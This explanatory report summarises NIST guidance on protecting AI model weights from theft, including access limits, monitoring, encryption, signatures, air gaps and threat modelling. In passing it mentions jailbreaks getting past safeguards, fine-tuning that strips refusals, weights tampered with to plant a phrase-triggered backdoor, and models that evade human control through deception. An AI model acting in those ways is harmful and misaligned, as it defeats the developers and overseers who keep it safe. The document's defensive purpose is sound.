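# NIST guidance on protecting AI model weights from theft

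## What are the two NIST documents, and why do model weights need protecting?

Model weights are the learned numbers that define a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run and alter the model without the company that made it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has written two documents that advise developers on protecting weights from theft. Special Publication (SP) 800-218A, completed in July 2024, is a guide to secure software development for AI. AI 800-1 covers the deliberate misuse of powerful models and exists in two public drafts, from July 2024 and January 2025. Both documents are voluntary for private companies.

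### What a thief gets

A language model turns text into numbers and combines them with billions of stored numbers, called weights, to predict the text that should come next. The weights start as random values, and training adjusts them in small steps, using a great deal of data, until the predictions are good. The program that runs the model is short by comparison and often not secret. Most of what the developer spent on computing power, data and staff time went into producing the weights.

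Model weights are also easy to carry. A leading model costs a fortune in computing to train, but a file transfer is enough to copy it. Fifty billion weights at two bytes each take up about 100 gigabytes, and a trillion take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

Many commercial models are closed, meaning the weights stay on servers the developer controls. Customers send a request over the internet, often through an application programming interface (API), and receive an answer. Much of the protection against misuse depends on this arrangement. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the first draft of AI 800-1, lists several such measures: software that monitors for misuse, blocks on unsafe requests, limits on offending users, and withdrawal of a model that proves too risky. (The institute, or AISI, was a body within NIST and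 was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025.) All of these measures operate at the developer's end of the connection, so they don't affect someone running a stolen copy on their own machines.

Other safeguards are part of the weights themselves. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a stolen copy keeps that training at first. But fine-tuning, which means further training on new data, can weaken or remove it, and a thief can fine-tune the model with nobody watching. AISI warned in the same draft that even customers who fine-tune a model through an API may reduce how often it refuses dangerous requests.

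The developer also cannot recall stolen weights. A company that finds a flaw in a model it hosts can fix the flaw or take the model offline, and either change applies to every user at once. Neither affects a stolen copy, and even if the police seize that copy, any duplicates still work. AISI observed that once weights are widely available, the options for rolling a model back or stopping its spread are "severely limited". It was discussing public release, but the same applies to stolen weights once the thief shares them.

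A persistent user of a hosted model can already get some of what a thief would gain by stealing its weights, and much of the rest is likely to become freely available before long. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in an update from a group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reported that sophisticated attackers got past model safeguards around half the time when they had ten attempts. It also put the best models with public weights less than a year behind the leading closed ones. These findings weaken the case for guarding weights somewhat but do not remove it. An attacker who tricks a hosted model leaves traces in the developer's records and can lose the account. And a typical lag of under a year does not predict when public models will gain a particular dangerous skill, such as helping a novice to make a pathogen.

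### Theft and open release

Some developers publish their weights on purpose. Anyone who downloads such an open-weight model can run it privately and retrain it, much as a thief could with stolen weights, but the developer had the chance to prepare for this. The second draft of AI 800-1, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), suggests that developers consider offering a model through an API so that they can study its effects before releasing the weights. Theft gives the developer no such trial period. The developer may not have finished testing the stolen model, or may have decided never to release it, and may not learn of the loss for some time.

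Open release gives a model to everyone, including researchers and defenders, whereas a theft may benefit only the thief. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), recognized that widely available weights bring "substantial benefits to innovation" as well as substantial security risks. It called for a separate public consultation on such weights.

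An open model's weights are public, so they don't need to be kept secret. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A; Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends that developers monitor the confidentiality of weights only for closed models. It recommends monitoring integrity for both open and closed models, because people who download an open model still need to know that nobody has tampered with it.

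### What NIST can require

NIST describes itself as a non-regulatory agency within the Department of Commerce. It works on measurement, standards and technology, and it cannot fine an AI company for careless security. It does, however, develop security standards and guidelines for federal information systems, including minimum requirements, under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, and the Secretary of Commerce can make some of them binding on agencies. Booth and colleagues wrote SP 800-218A under that act, but organizations outside government may use it voluntarily. They call it a starting point and "not a checklist", and expect each organization to weigh risk, cost and feasibility and to leave out what does not apply.

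AISI took the same line on AI 800-1. The first draft opens by offering "guidelines"; in the second draft the phrase became "voluntary guidelines".

SP 800-218A is final, but AI 800-1 is still a draft. NIST published a draft of SP 800-218A and took public comments, as it typically does, and its Editorial Review Board approved the final text on July 25, 2024. A company that promises its customers conformity with SP 800-218A can therefore point to fixed wording. In March 2026 NIST still listed both versions of AI 800-1 as current drafts, so anyone who cites it has to specify the version, and NIST could still change or drop any of its recommendations. Neither final nor draft status makes the advice compulsory for companies.

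### The order behind both documents

Both documents stem from Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023. Section 4.1(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, 270 days to establish AI guidelines. It called for a companion to the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), NIST's general collection of secure software practices, that would cover generative AI and what the order calls dual-use foundation models. This companion became SP 800-218A. An instruction about red-teaming (structured attempts to find a system's flaws) also called for guidelines on assessing and managing the safety, security and trustworthiness of dual-use foundation models. AISI wrote AI 800-1 in response, and the second draft also cites the National AI Initiative Act and a presidential memorandum of October 2024. Neither of these provisions in section 4.1(a) contains the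 word "weights", and it was NIST that decided to include them in both documents.

The order defines a dual-use foundation model as one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that shows "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security", the economy or public health. Its examples are models that make it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful automated cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. A model also counts if someone could easily modify it to perform this way, and it still counts if its developer has added safeguards against such uses. This definition suits the problem of theft because a thief will use the model without its safeguards.

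The definition is less helpful to a developer who wants to know whether a given model is covered, because although parameters are easy to count, "serious risk" is a matter of judgment. In *GovAI Comments on NIST AI 800 1*, Chan and Anderljung, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told NIST that it should specify what constitutes a dual-use foundation model.

Section 4.2 of Biden's order did impose a reporting duty. It told the Secretary of Commerce to require companies developing potential dual-use foundation models to report who owned and possessed the weights, and what physical and cybersecurity measures protected them. Until the Secretary set other conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It set no minimum level of protection, so a company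 with weak security could comply by describing it accurately. President Donald Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

The two documents appeared in this sequence:

- **April 29, 2024.** Booth and colleagues published the draft of SP 800-218A, with comments due by June 2.
- **July 26, 2024.** On the last of the 270 days, NIST released the final SP 800-218A and the first draft of AI 800-1. Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024), a law firm's summary, gives September 9 as the deadline for comments on the draft.
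- **January 15, 2025.** AISI released the second draft of AI 800-1, after feedback from more than 70 experts. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* invited further comments until March 15.

### Two reasons to guard the same file

SP 800-218A is a Community Profile, NIST's term for a version of a general framework adapted to one use. NIST intends developers to read it alongside the SSDF, which it supplements. SP 800-218A treats weights as one of several software assets that need secure storage, including the models themselves, the training pipelines, and the reward models that score outputs during training. As with other software, restricting access helps prevent theft, makes it harder for attackers to study the software for weaknesses, and guards against tampering.

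The guidance is for anyone who produces generative AI, whether or not the model could hurt anybody, so it applies even to a firm that trains an image generator for furniture catalogs. It is also for companies that build on such models or buy the resulting systems. It covers only cybersecurity risk during development, not the deployment and operation of AI systems or the harm a thief might do to the public with a stolen model.

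AI 800-1 is entirely about managing misuse risk, which combines the probability that someone deliberately uses a model to cause harm with the size of that harm. AISI sets developers seven objectives, from anticipating misuse before training to monitoring for it after release and telling the public how they manage it. Preventing theft is the third, because a theft could give a dangerous capability to someone the developer would never have served. AISI therefore asked for protection against theft only where it is necessary to manage misuse risk. A developer whose model could help to build a biological weapon would have a great deal to do under this document, while the furniture firm would have little, however much its weights were worth to a competitor.

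A recurring question in this subject is whether protection should depend on how dangerous the model is or how capable the thief is. Under the first approach, a developer estimates the harm a theft could cause and spends more on security as that estimate rises. Under the second, the developer decides which attackers the weights must withstand, whether a lone amateur, a criminal group or a state intelligence service, and builds defenses to stop them. The two approaches often lead to similar defenses, since dangerous models attract capable thieves, but they can differ. A state might want a harmless model for its commercial value, and a developer who based security on harm would then have too little to keep the state out. Or a developer might recognize that a model is very dangerous and add many controls, but still lose the weights to an intelligence service because nobody had checked whether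 the defenses could withstand one.

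## What does SP 800-218A tell a developer to do with model weights?

SP 800-218A recommends that developers keep model weights in restricted storage, let staff use the weights without handling the file, watch for copying and tampering, and add stronger controls where the risk justifies them. Most of this advice is in tasks PS.1.1 and PS.1.3. Supporting tasks cover the computers used for training, the alerts those computers should raise, and the checks a customer can make on a released model.

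### The layout of the profile

Most of the document is a table that follows the structure of the SSDF. The table has four groups: Prepare the Organization (PO), Protect Software (PS), Produce Well-Secured Software (PW) and Respond to Vulnerabilities (RV). Each group contains practices (broad aims), and each practice contains tasks (actions that serve the aim). For example, practice PS.1 is to protect code and data from unauthorized access and tampering, and one of its tasks, PS.1.3, is to protect model weights and configuration parameters.

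The table has 48 tasks. Most come unchanged from version 1.1 of the SSDF. Six are new, and PS.1.3 is one of them.

SP 800-218A lists advice specific to AI next to each task. An item marked R is a recommendation, something the developer should do but isn't required to. An item marked C is a consideration, something the developer should think about doing, and an item marked N is a note that adds information. For example, PS.1.3.R4 is the fourth recommendation under task PS.1.3.

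Each task also has a priority. High means the task is critically important to the security of AI development compared with other tasks, Medium means it directly supports that security, and Low means it helps but is generally no more important than most other tasks. PS.1.1 and PS.1.3 are both High, but so are 19 others, so a developer with a small budget cannot use the priority alone to decide where to start.

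The priorities rank tasks against each other and do not depend on how dangerous a model is or how skilled its attackers are. PS.1.3 is rated High both for a firm with a furniture image generator and for a laboratory whose model could help someone make a pathogen. NIST offers the ratings as a starting point, and either developer could replace them with its own.

### Who can reach the weights

Under PS.1.1, the SSDF's general task on storing code, only the people, tools and services that need the code should have access to it. Weights are not code in the usual sense, because no programmer writes them and nobody can read them to see what they do. SP 800-218A observes that AI blurs the boundary between a system's code and its data, and it includes weights in secure code storage under PS.1.1 and treats them as data under PS.1.3. The developer doesn't have to keep the weights, training pipelines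 and other elements in one place or protect them all by the same mechanism.

PS.1.1 is based on least privilege, which means that each person or program gets only the access its task requires. An engineer who cleans training text doesn't need to open the weights. A program that saves new weights during training has to write files but may not have to read old ones. If an attacker steals a password, least privilege limits the damage to what that account could do. It also reduces the number of employees who could copy the weights. SP 800-218A applies least privilege to models wherever a developer stores or runs them.

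SP 800-218A also makes a stricter recommendation: "Permit indirect access only to model weights." The wording is awkward, but it must mean that people should reach the weights only through an intermediary. For example, a researcher who wants to know how a model scores on a mathematics test would send the test to an internal service, which loads the weights, runs the model and returns the scores. The researcher never holds the file. This prevents the simplest kind of theft, in which an employee, or an intruder with an employee's password, copies the weights from a storage folder. However, the service becomes a target because it must be able to read the weights. An attacker who can make it run other code may be able to copy the weights through it.

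SP 800-218A also suggests, as a consideration, "preventing all human access to model weights". Approved programs could open the file, but no person could, not even storage administrators. This would address insiders who abuse legitimate access. It would also be inconvenient, because engineers sometimes need to examine a damaged file and some researchers study the weights directly to learn how a model works. That may be why this item is only a consideration, though the profile includes no explanation.

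SP 800-218A also recommends that developers store reward models separately from the AI models and data. It adds that they should consider requiring all model development to take place in environments the organization has approved, which would rule out keeping a copy of the weights on someone's laptop or personal cloud account.

### A task written for weights

PS.1.3 tells developers to protect "all model weights and configuration parameter data from unauthorized access and modification". The SSDF had no equivalent, because ordinary software has no single data file that holds nearly all of a product's value.

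SP 800-218A recommends keeping weights separate from the data that developers use to train, test, fine-tune and align the model. If they are separate, one stolen account does not give access to both. Someone who slips harmful examples into the training data would also have to break into a second system to alter the finished weights. The document also recommends least privilege for weights, configuration parameters and services during development.

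SP 800-218A also recommends continuously monitoring the confidentiality and integrity of weights. Confidentiality means keeping information from people who should not have it, so theft violates it. Integrity means keeping information free from unauthorized change. An attacker could violate integrity without stealing anything, for example by altering a coding model's weights so that it inserts a security hole whenever a certain phrase appears.

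A developer can detect tampering by examining the weights file, because tampering changes it. Copying leaves the file unchanged, so to detect theft the developer has to watch which accounts read the file, from which machines and at what hours, and how much data then leaves the network.

Monitoring has to be able to catch both fast and slow theft. A 100-gigabyte model takes about 13 minutes to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, so an analyst who reads the logs the next morning will learn of the theft too late to stop it. A thief can also avoid a sudden surge in traffic by sending one gigabyte a day, which would take 100 days for the same model.

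The profile limits confidentiality monitoring to closed models, but the rest of the task applies to open models too. It does not address models that are closed now but will be released later. A developer who plans to publish a model next month may have good reason to keep its weights secret until safety testing is finished, and would be wise to treat the model as closed until release day.

### The additional controls

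PS.1.3.R4 recommends "additional risk-proportionate cybersecurity practices" and names five examples: encryption, cryptographic hashes, digital signatures, multi-party authorization and air-gapped environments. The developer judges the size of the risk and chooses controls to match. The recommendation does not specify any attacker that the controls must withstand.

**Encryption** scrambles a file so that it can be read only with a secret key. It protects against someone who steals a drive, finds a forgotten backup, or intercepts the file on its way between data centers. But a computer ordinarily has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and while they are decrypted, an attacker who controls the machine may be able to read them from memory. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a NIST draft on cloud computing, describes confidential computing, which addresses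 this by keeping data encrypted in memory while the processor works on it. SP 800-218A does not specify whether "encryption" should extend that far. The key also needs as much protection as the weights did, since a thief who has both the key and the encrypted file has the model.

A **cryptographic hash** is a short fingerprint of a file. The widely used function SHA-256 turns any input, from a sentence to 100 gigabytes of weights, into a string of 256 bits. The same file always produces the same string, and changing a single weight produces a completely different one. The developer records the hash of the weights when training ends and computes it again before using the file. If the two hashes differ, the file has changed, through tampering or a storage fault. If they match, the file is almost certainly the original, because cryptographic hash functions are designed to make finding a different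 file with the same hash infeasible.

A hash does not stop copying, and it cannot reveal copying because a perfect copy has the same hash as the original. At most, a matching hash would confirm the source of an unaltered file found on the internet.

**A digital signature** can reveal tampering that a plain hash check would miss because the attacker replaced both the weights and the recorded hash. To sign a file, the developer combines its hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can produce it, so the attacker needs that key as well as access to the storage. A valid signature shows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. It does not show that the model was sound when signed, so a developer could unknowingly sign a model trained on poisoned data.

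**Multi-party authorization** requires two or more people to approve a sensitive action, such as copying weights to another data center. It protects against one dishonest employee or an intruder who has taken over one account. Two colluding employees can defeat it, and so can one administrator who is able to switch the rule off. It works best when the storage system enforces it, because otherwise it depends on everyone choosing to obey.

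**An air-gapped environment** has no connection to the internet or other outside networks. An attacker in another country can't log in remotely, and a malicious program that gets inside has no easy way to send the weights out. The remaining routes are physical, such as a portable drive, a visitor, an employee, or equipment tampered with before delivery. An air gap also makes the model hard to use. A company that sells access to a model over the internet can't air-gap the servers that answer its customers, but it could air-gap backup copies or an unreleased model.

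Two of these five examples, hashes and signatures, protect only integrity. Encryption, multi-party authorization and air gaps do more to prevent theft. A developer who adopted only the first two would not make the weights any harder to steal.

A table from the research organization RAND matches controls with the attacks they address. It pairs encryption of weights and role-based access (permissions that depend on a person's job) with threats that include model theft and supply chain attacks. It also lists regular backups in secure locations as a control relevant to model theft. Backups let a developer recover from deletion or sabotage, but they do not prevent theft, and every backup is another copy to guard. SP 800-218A gives much less detail. For both PS.1.1 and PS.1.3, it refers readers to a single entry, on model theft, in the security organization OWASP's list of the top ten risks to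 language model applications.

### The supporting tasks

PO.5.1, which has a High priority, covers separating the environments in which a company develops software, such as those for experiments, training, testing and distribution. If they all share accounts and a network, an attacker who breaks into the least secure one can move on to the weights. SP 800-218A lists isolation, segmentation, containment and access through APIs as ways to keep environments apart. It presents this separation as a consideration, and only "to the extent feasible".

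The task's firmer recommendations cover activity inside each environment. Developers should apply least privilege to training pipelines and model registries, the catalogs that record each version of a model. They should continuously monitor the registry for changes and for plaintext secrets, meaning passwords and keys left readable in a file. A decryption key pasted into a shared notebook can let someone decrypt the weights. Developers should also limit how much people can use a model during development. These limits hinder an attacker who, without accessing the weights file, sends the model a huge number of questions and trains an imitation on the answers.

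Staff laptops and workstations fall under PO.5.2, which covers securing developers' machines. SP 800-218A gives this task Medium priority and adds no AI-specific advice, so developers have to rely on the general SSDF.

PO.5.3 is another of the six new tasks and also has High priority. It calls for continuous security monitoring of every component that hosts a model or related resources, and it names weights among those resources. The monitoring tools should raise an alert when activity involving a model passes a risk threshold or otherwise deserves investigation. NIST leaves the threshold to the developer. One company might set an alert for any transfer of more than a gigabyte from the training network, and another for any read of the weights by a human account. A low threshold detects more thefts but produces more false alarms, which staff may learn to ignore.

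PS.2.1, which has Medium priority, covers models that developers distribute to others. Developers should give the people who acquire a model cryptographic hashes or digital signatures for the model, its components and its documentation, and should sign later changes to the model. These measures protect only integrity. For example, a hospital that downloads an open-weight model from a third-party website can check that it received the file the developer published.

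Task PW.1.1 is to model the risks to the software. In threat modeling, a developer lists what an attacker might want, works out how the attacker could get it, and decides where a defense would stop the attack. SP 800-218A lists theft of model weights among the threats to include, along with others such as poisoned training data and supply chain attacks, and suggests updating the analysis for later versions of a model. The task has a High priority. It may be the most useful task in the profile for addressing theft, because it is where a developer would consider who wants the weights and what "risk-proportionate" should mean. The profile doesn't specify how skilled a thief the developer should assume.

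Some other items affect weights less directly. Models can reveal pieces of their training data, so under PS.3.2 developers should track models trained on sensitive data, such as health records, and decide whether only people already cleared for that data should have access to the model. PW.6.1 suggests secure methods of serialization, the process of saving a model as a file. Some file formats can carry code that runs when someone loads the model, so a malicious weight file could give an attacker control of the machine. PW.4.4 recommends verifying an acquired model's integrity and origin, and scanning it, before using it.

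### One checkpoint, from creation to storage

Suppose a company is training a closed model with fifty billion weights. Every few hours the training program saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights, so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. Each checkpoint is about 100 gigabytes, or more if the company also saves other values it needs to resume training. An early checkpoint is of little use to a thief, but one from the last week of training may be nearly as good as the finished model.

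Before training starts, the company draws up its threat model under PW.1.1. The company notes that a thief might want late checkpoints and would probably get them through an engineer's stolen account, a dishonest employee or an exposed backup. It sets up a training environment separate from the one where researchers try out ideas, as PO.5.1 suggests, and stores the training data separately from the checkpoints, as PS.1.3 recommends.

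To save a checkpoint, the training program runs under its own account. Under least privilege, that account can write new checkpoints but cannot delete old ones or send files elsewhere. The program computes a hash of the checkpoint, and a signing service signs the hash. The program then encrypts the file, writes it to the checkpoint store and adds an entry to the model registry. A separate system holds the decryption key and releases it only to approved services.

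The next day a researcher wants to know whether the model has improved. Under PS.1.1 she cannot download the checkpoint, so she submits a job to an evaluation service. The service fetches the file and the key, checks the signature, runs the tests and returns the scores. If somebody had altered the checkpoint overnight, the signature check would fail and the service would not load it.

The monitoring that PO.5.3 recommends records each time an account reads the checkpoint. It raises an alert if an unfamiliar account tries to read it or if an unusual amount of data leaves the environment. When the company wants a copy in a second data center, the storage system will not start the transfer until two managers approve it.

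At the end of the training run, the company has dozens of checkpoints. None of the profile's AI-specific items covers how many to keep or when to delete the rest. PS.3.1, which is rated Low priority, recommends archiving the files that belong to each software release and notes that models may need to be added to the organization's asset inventory. Most checkpoints are never released, so a company that followed the profile closely could still end up storing and guarding dozens of nearly finished models.

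### What the profile leaves to the developer

The profile is "not a checklist", so two companies can both say they use it while protecting their weights very differently. One might adopt indirect access, multi-party authorization and an air gap, while the other might judge its risk modest and stop at passwords and encrypted drives. NIST does not ask developers to publish their reasoning for such choices, but it recommends that they document the parts of a model that their secure development practices do not cover. Those parts are likely to include the weights, because training and fine-tuning determine their final form, and Booth and colleagues see limits on how fully a developer can track what happened during those stages.

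The scope of SP 800-218A ends at development, but a deployed model uses the same weights, often copied onto many internet-connected servers. PS.1.1 recommends limiting direct access to models wherever a developer stores or executes them, which seems to cover the servers that customers use, while PS.1.3 restricts access to weights "during development". A developer would be unwise to treat the end of the document's scope as a reason to relax the controls at launch. NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) covers facilities for running models as well as for training them.

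More than one company may hold the weights. A laboratory might train a model on a cloud provider's machines, and a third firm might host it for customers. Booth and colleagues expect such companies to share responsibility, and suggest that a customer sign an agreement setting out who performs each task and how each party will attest that it has done so. This division matters for weights because a laboratory that restricts its own staff's access still depends on the provider to restrict access by the machines' administrators.

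The profile also doesn't explain how to carry out its tasks. It recommends that developers monitor weights continuously, but doesn't specify which events to log, how long to keep the logs or how quickly to respond. NIST was considering adding implementation examples, single sentences that each suggest a way to carry out part of a task. In the meantime, it directs readers to the examples in version 1.1 of the general SSDF, to which NIST's *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025) is a draft successor. Version 1.1 has examples for PS.1.1, which comes from the SSDF, but none for PO.5.3 or for PS.1.3, the task written specifically for weights, because it does not contain those two tasks.

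One reason to leave methods open is that tools change quickly. Another is that a method that suits a laboratory with thousands of processors may be useless to a company fine-tuning a small model on one machine. Developers could also follow detailed instructions without thinking. But a small company without security specialists would probably benefit from an example of a reasonable version of "indirect access only".

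### From the April draft to the final text

The wording on weights grew firmer between April and July 2024. OpenPolicy (2024), a company that helps technology firms take part in policymaking, sent NIST a letter that quotes most of the draft item by item and proposes changes. Set beside the final text, the draft as quoted there shows these differences on weights and the systems around them:

| Task | April 2024 draft | Added or changed in the final text |
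|---|---|---|
| PS.1.1 | Minimize direct access to models and their elements; consider preventing all human access to weights | Permit only indirect access to weights |
| PS.1.3 | Extra controls such as encryption, multi-party authorization and air-gapped environments | Cryptographic hashes and digital signatures join the examples |
| PO.5.1 | Limit use by model users; consider separating execution environments | Five more recommendations, including least privilege for pipelines and registries and a watch for plaintext secrets |
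| PO.5.3 | Monitor security and performance of components that host models or weights | Monitor security only |
| PS.3.2 | Track the origin of a model and its components | Decide whether to restrict access to models trained on sensitive data |
| PW.6.1 | No advice specific to AI | Consider secure ways of saving models as files |

The new line in PS.1.1 matters most for preventing theft. Under the draft, a developer could let a few trusted engineers open the weights directly and still follow every recommendation. Under the final text, it should not give even those engineers direct access. NIST kept the older recommendation to minimize direct access, which still matters for models and elements other than weights. The hashes and signatures in PS.1.3 improve protection against tampering but not against theft.

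Much of the advice was already in the draft, which told developers to keep weights separate from training data, apply least privilege, include weight theft in threat modeling, and monitor confidentiality only for closed models.

NIST (2024) lists the organizations and individuals who commented on the draft. They include OpenAI and Google, which have valuable weights to protect, as well as IBM, Lockheed Martin, the AI safety groups Conjecture and Control AI, and the AI security companies HiddenLayer and Protect AI. Most comments arrived on or just before the deadline, and NIST approved the final text 53 days later.

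OpenPolicy mainly asked for more automation in protecting weights. It wanted PS.1.1 to mention automated access controls and monitoring tools, and PS.1.3 to mention tools for segregating weights from data. NIST adopted neither phrase. OpenPolicy works with companies that sell AI security products, including HiddenLayer, so it had a commercial interest in this wording, but automation is a reasonable request because a theft can take only minutes. Elsewhere in its letter, OpenPolicy warned that a model's outputs can leak sensitive information even when nobody accesses the underlying data, and called for real-time monitoring to catch these leaks. Its proposed changes did not include the rule on indirect access.

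BSA (2024), a trade association for software companies, asked NIST to keep its flexible, risk-based approach, and NIST did. This lets each developer choose its own extra controls for weights. BSA also wanted changes to a recommendation about returning to an earlier model when a problem appears. The draft told developers to be prepared to roll back, since that might be the most feasible response in some cases. The final version of RV.2.2 tells them to set criteria for when to stop using a model and when to return to a previous version. Under either wording, a developer who wants to be able to roll back has to keep old weights, which may be less well protected from theft than the current ones.

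The anti-abuse industry association M3AAWG did not mention weights in its *Comments of the Messaging Malware Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group*. It suggested framing the guidance around an AI development life cycle, to emphasize the steps that ordinary software lacks, and it wanted more on supply chains because most organizations will rely on models that others have built. The final text still follows the SSDF's software life cycle, but it also recommends that developers apply controls throughout the AI development life cycle, beyond the traditional software one. That recommendation does not appear in the draft as OpenPolicy quoted it. It is a sensible extension for weights, which are created during training, a stage that ordinary software does not have.

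## What did the first draft of AI 800-1 ask developers to do about model theft?

The first draft of AI 800-1, from the U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI), asked developers to estimate, before training a model, how likely someone was to steal it and how much harm the thief could do with it. If the risk was higher than a developer was prepared to accept, the draft said the developer should change its plans or stop. SP 800-218A's advice on weights is mostly about how to store and handle them, while the AISI draft also asked developers to consider whether they could protect the weights well enough to create them at all.

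AISI organized the draft around seven objectives. Developers should (1) anticipate how people might misuse a model, (2) plan how to manage that risk, (3) manage the risk of model theft, (4) measure the risk of misuse, (5deploy the model only when the risk is under control, (6) watch for misuse after deployment and respond to it, and (7) be open about how they do this. Each objective came with suggested practices, recommendations for carrying them out, and a list of records a developer could share as evidence. Developers could use other practices, preferably explaining why those work at least as well.

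### What AISI counted as theft

AISI's definition of model theft includes unauthorized access to any information that "substantially aids an actor in recreating an AI model or its capabilities of concern". A capability of concern is one that could help someone do serious harm to the public, such as skill at designing pathogens. AISI gives weights and code as examples of such information, but a training method could also qualify if it let the thief build a different model with the same dangerous capability.

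The definition also covers people who get past the security around a model and use it without copying anything. For example, an intruder might log in to an unreleased model with an engineer's password and ask it for help with a cyberattack. The definition probably doesn't cover customers who trick a public chatbot into answering a forbidden question, because the developer gave them access. AISI dealt with such tricks, called jailbreaks, under other objectives.

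Objective 3 is narrower than this definition. It refers to stealing information and assets that would let someone recreate the model, so it does not cover an intruder who has the password.

### Threat profiles, thresholds and a security plan

A developer needs the results of the first two objectives to carry out Objective 3. Under Practice 1.1, the developer writes threat profiles, each naming an attacker, the harmful task the attacker intends, and the model capabilities that would help. One profile might describe a small extremist group that wants to make a toxin and needs help with the chemistry. Under Practice 1.2, the developer estimates how much damage the group could do if it succeeded and how often such groups might try.

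The developer should also compare the model's help with what the group could get from other models and tools. If a free model is just as useful for making the toxin, the group gains little by stealing the closed one. The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies, universities and nonprofits that promotes open AI development, urged NIST to base the whole document on this comparison, which gives what specialists call marginal risk. Objective 3 does not mention the comparison, but it still affects the theft assessment because developers set their risk limits partly from the estimates in Practice 1.2.

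Developers set those limits under Practice 2.1. For each threat profile, they choose a risk threshold, the point at which they consider the risk of misuse unacceptable. They should consider how much cheaper the model would make the harmful task, how many more people could carry it out, and on what scale. They should also weigh the model's benefits and any legal obligations.

Under Practice 2.2, the developer draws up a roadmap. If misuse risk makes protection against theft necessary, the roadmap should include security goals, a timeline for meeting them, and a plan for what to do if the risk becomes unacceptable before the security is ready. The timeline matters because some defenses, such as a redesigned network, can take longer to build than a model takes to train. Chan, Anderljung, and three colleagues commented that Practice 2.2 should mention physical safeguards as well as cybersecurity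 and protection against insiders.

### Estimating the chance of theft

Practice 3.1 asks the developer to assess the risk of theft by each attacker it has identified, based on that attacker's resources, motivations, tactics and sophistication. A criminal gang, for example, might want a model that writes malicious software but lack the skill to steal it. AISI's notes on this step cite a RAND report on securing model weights, which sorts attackers by ability.

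This method can mislead a developer when the thief and the eventual user are different people. The extremist group probably can't break into a leading AI company, but it could download the weights after a more skilled thief had leaked them. A developer that considered only the group's hacking ability would greatly underestimate the risk. AISI's phrase "relevant threat actors" is broad enough to cover the leaker, but the developer would have to think to include the leaker.

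AISI also told developers to consider insiders, meaning people involved in building or deploying the model who act maliciously or help an outsider. An insider can change the estimate a great deal, since a gang with no technical skill could still bribe or threaten an engineer.

To gather evidence of its security, a developer can start by checking how well it follows established cybersecurity practices, such as those in SP 800-218A. But this shows only which controls the developer has, not whether they would stop a particular attacker. AISI therefore suggested two kinds of test. In a penetration test, specialists look for exploitable weaknesses in a given system, such as the server that stores checkpoints. A cybersecurity red team plays an attacker with a goal, such as getting the weights out of the company, and may try any route, including deceiving an administrator over the phone.

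AISI only asked developers to "consider" these tests, and gave no advice under Practice 3.1 on how to run them. It was much more specific in Objective 4 about red teams that try to misuse a model. AISI said those teams should consist of outside experts with no conflicting incentives, and that the developer should compare the team's skills, time and resources with the attacker's and allow for any gap. The same advice makes sense for theft. If a few consultants fail to steal the weights in two weeks, that is weak evidence that an intelligence service would fail if it kept trying for a year.

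### The rule on halting development

Under Objective 3, if a model relies on confidentiality to manage misuse risk, the developer should build it only when the risk of theft is "sufficiently mitigated".

A model relies on confidentiality if the developer's plan for preventing misuse works only while the weights stay secret. This is true of a model whose developer plans to block dangerous requests on its own servers, because the blocks would not affect a stolen copy. The rule does not apply to a harmless image generator, whose theft might cost the developer money but would not endanger the public.

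The rule also does not apply to a model whose developer intends to publish the weights and has found the misuse risk of doing so acceptable. The AI Alliance worried that Objective 3 might still imply that models should be closed. It asked AISI to say that confidentiality matters only for proprietary models, and only where the risk of theft is significant and the developer cannot reduce it by other means. AISI's wording already limited the rule to models that depend on secrecy, so the objection is mostly about clarity, but AISI could easily have added an explicit sentence on open models.

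The rule applies before training because weights become a target as soon as they exist. A developer that has already paid for a training run also has a strong reason to decide that its security is good enough.

Practice 3.2 asks the developer to assess the risk from theft by combining the model's expected capabilities with the probability that it will be stolen, then to compare that risk with its own tolerance. If the risk is too high, the developer should adjust or halt further development until the risk falls within its thresholds.

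Chan and Anderljung pointed out that the draft has no guidance on whether the two estimates should be numerical or descriptive, who should make them, or how to combine them. They also found that AISI used "risk threshold" and "risk tolerance" without defining either, and that "threshold" mostly refers to the risk of harm but refers to the risk of theft in the recommendation on halting.

Under a limit on harm, even a small chance of theft could be too much for a very dangerous model, while a fairly large chance might be tolerable for a mildly dangerous one. A limit on theft alone would require the same protection for both. A limit on harm fits the rest of Practice 3.2 better, since there would be no reason to combine capabilities with the probability of theft if only the probability counted.

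Developers also cannot test a model that does not exist yet, so Practice 1.3 tells them to forecast its capabilities from those of similar models and to judge how uncertain the forecast is. If the forecast leaves open a significant risk, they should consider measuring capabilities at intervals during development. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, welcomed the guidance on theft in particular but doubted that this approach would work, because the uncertainty in predicting capabilities and linking them to harm might be too large for the results to guide action. That is a serious problem for a rule that depends on a forecast, but it is not a good reason to train first and assess later. MIRI itself argued that uncertainty often calls for more caution.

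AISI told developers to revisit their estimates periodically, and before any decision likely to significantly increase a model's dangerous capabilities. This would catch a model that turned out more capable than expected. But halting further development does not protect weights already in storage, and Objective 3 does not cover whether the developer should then delete them or move them offline.

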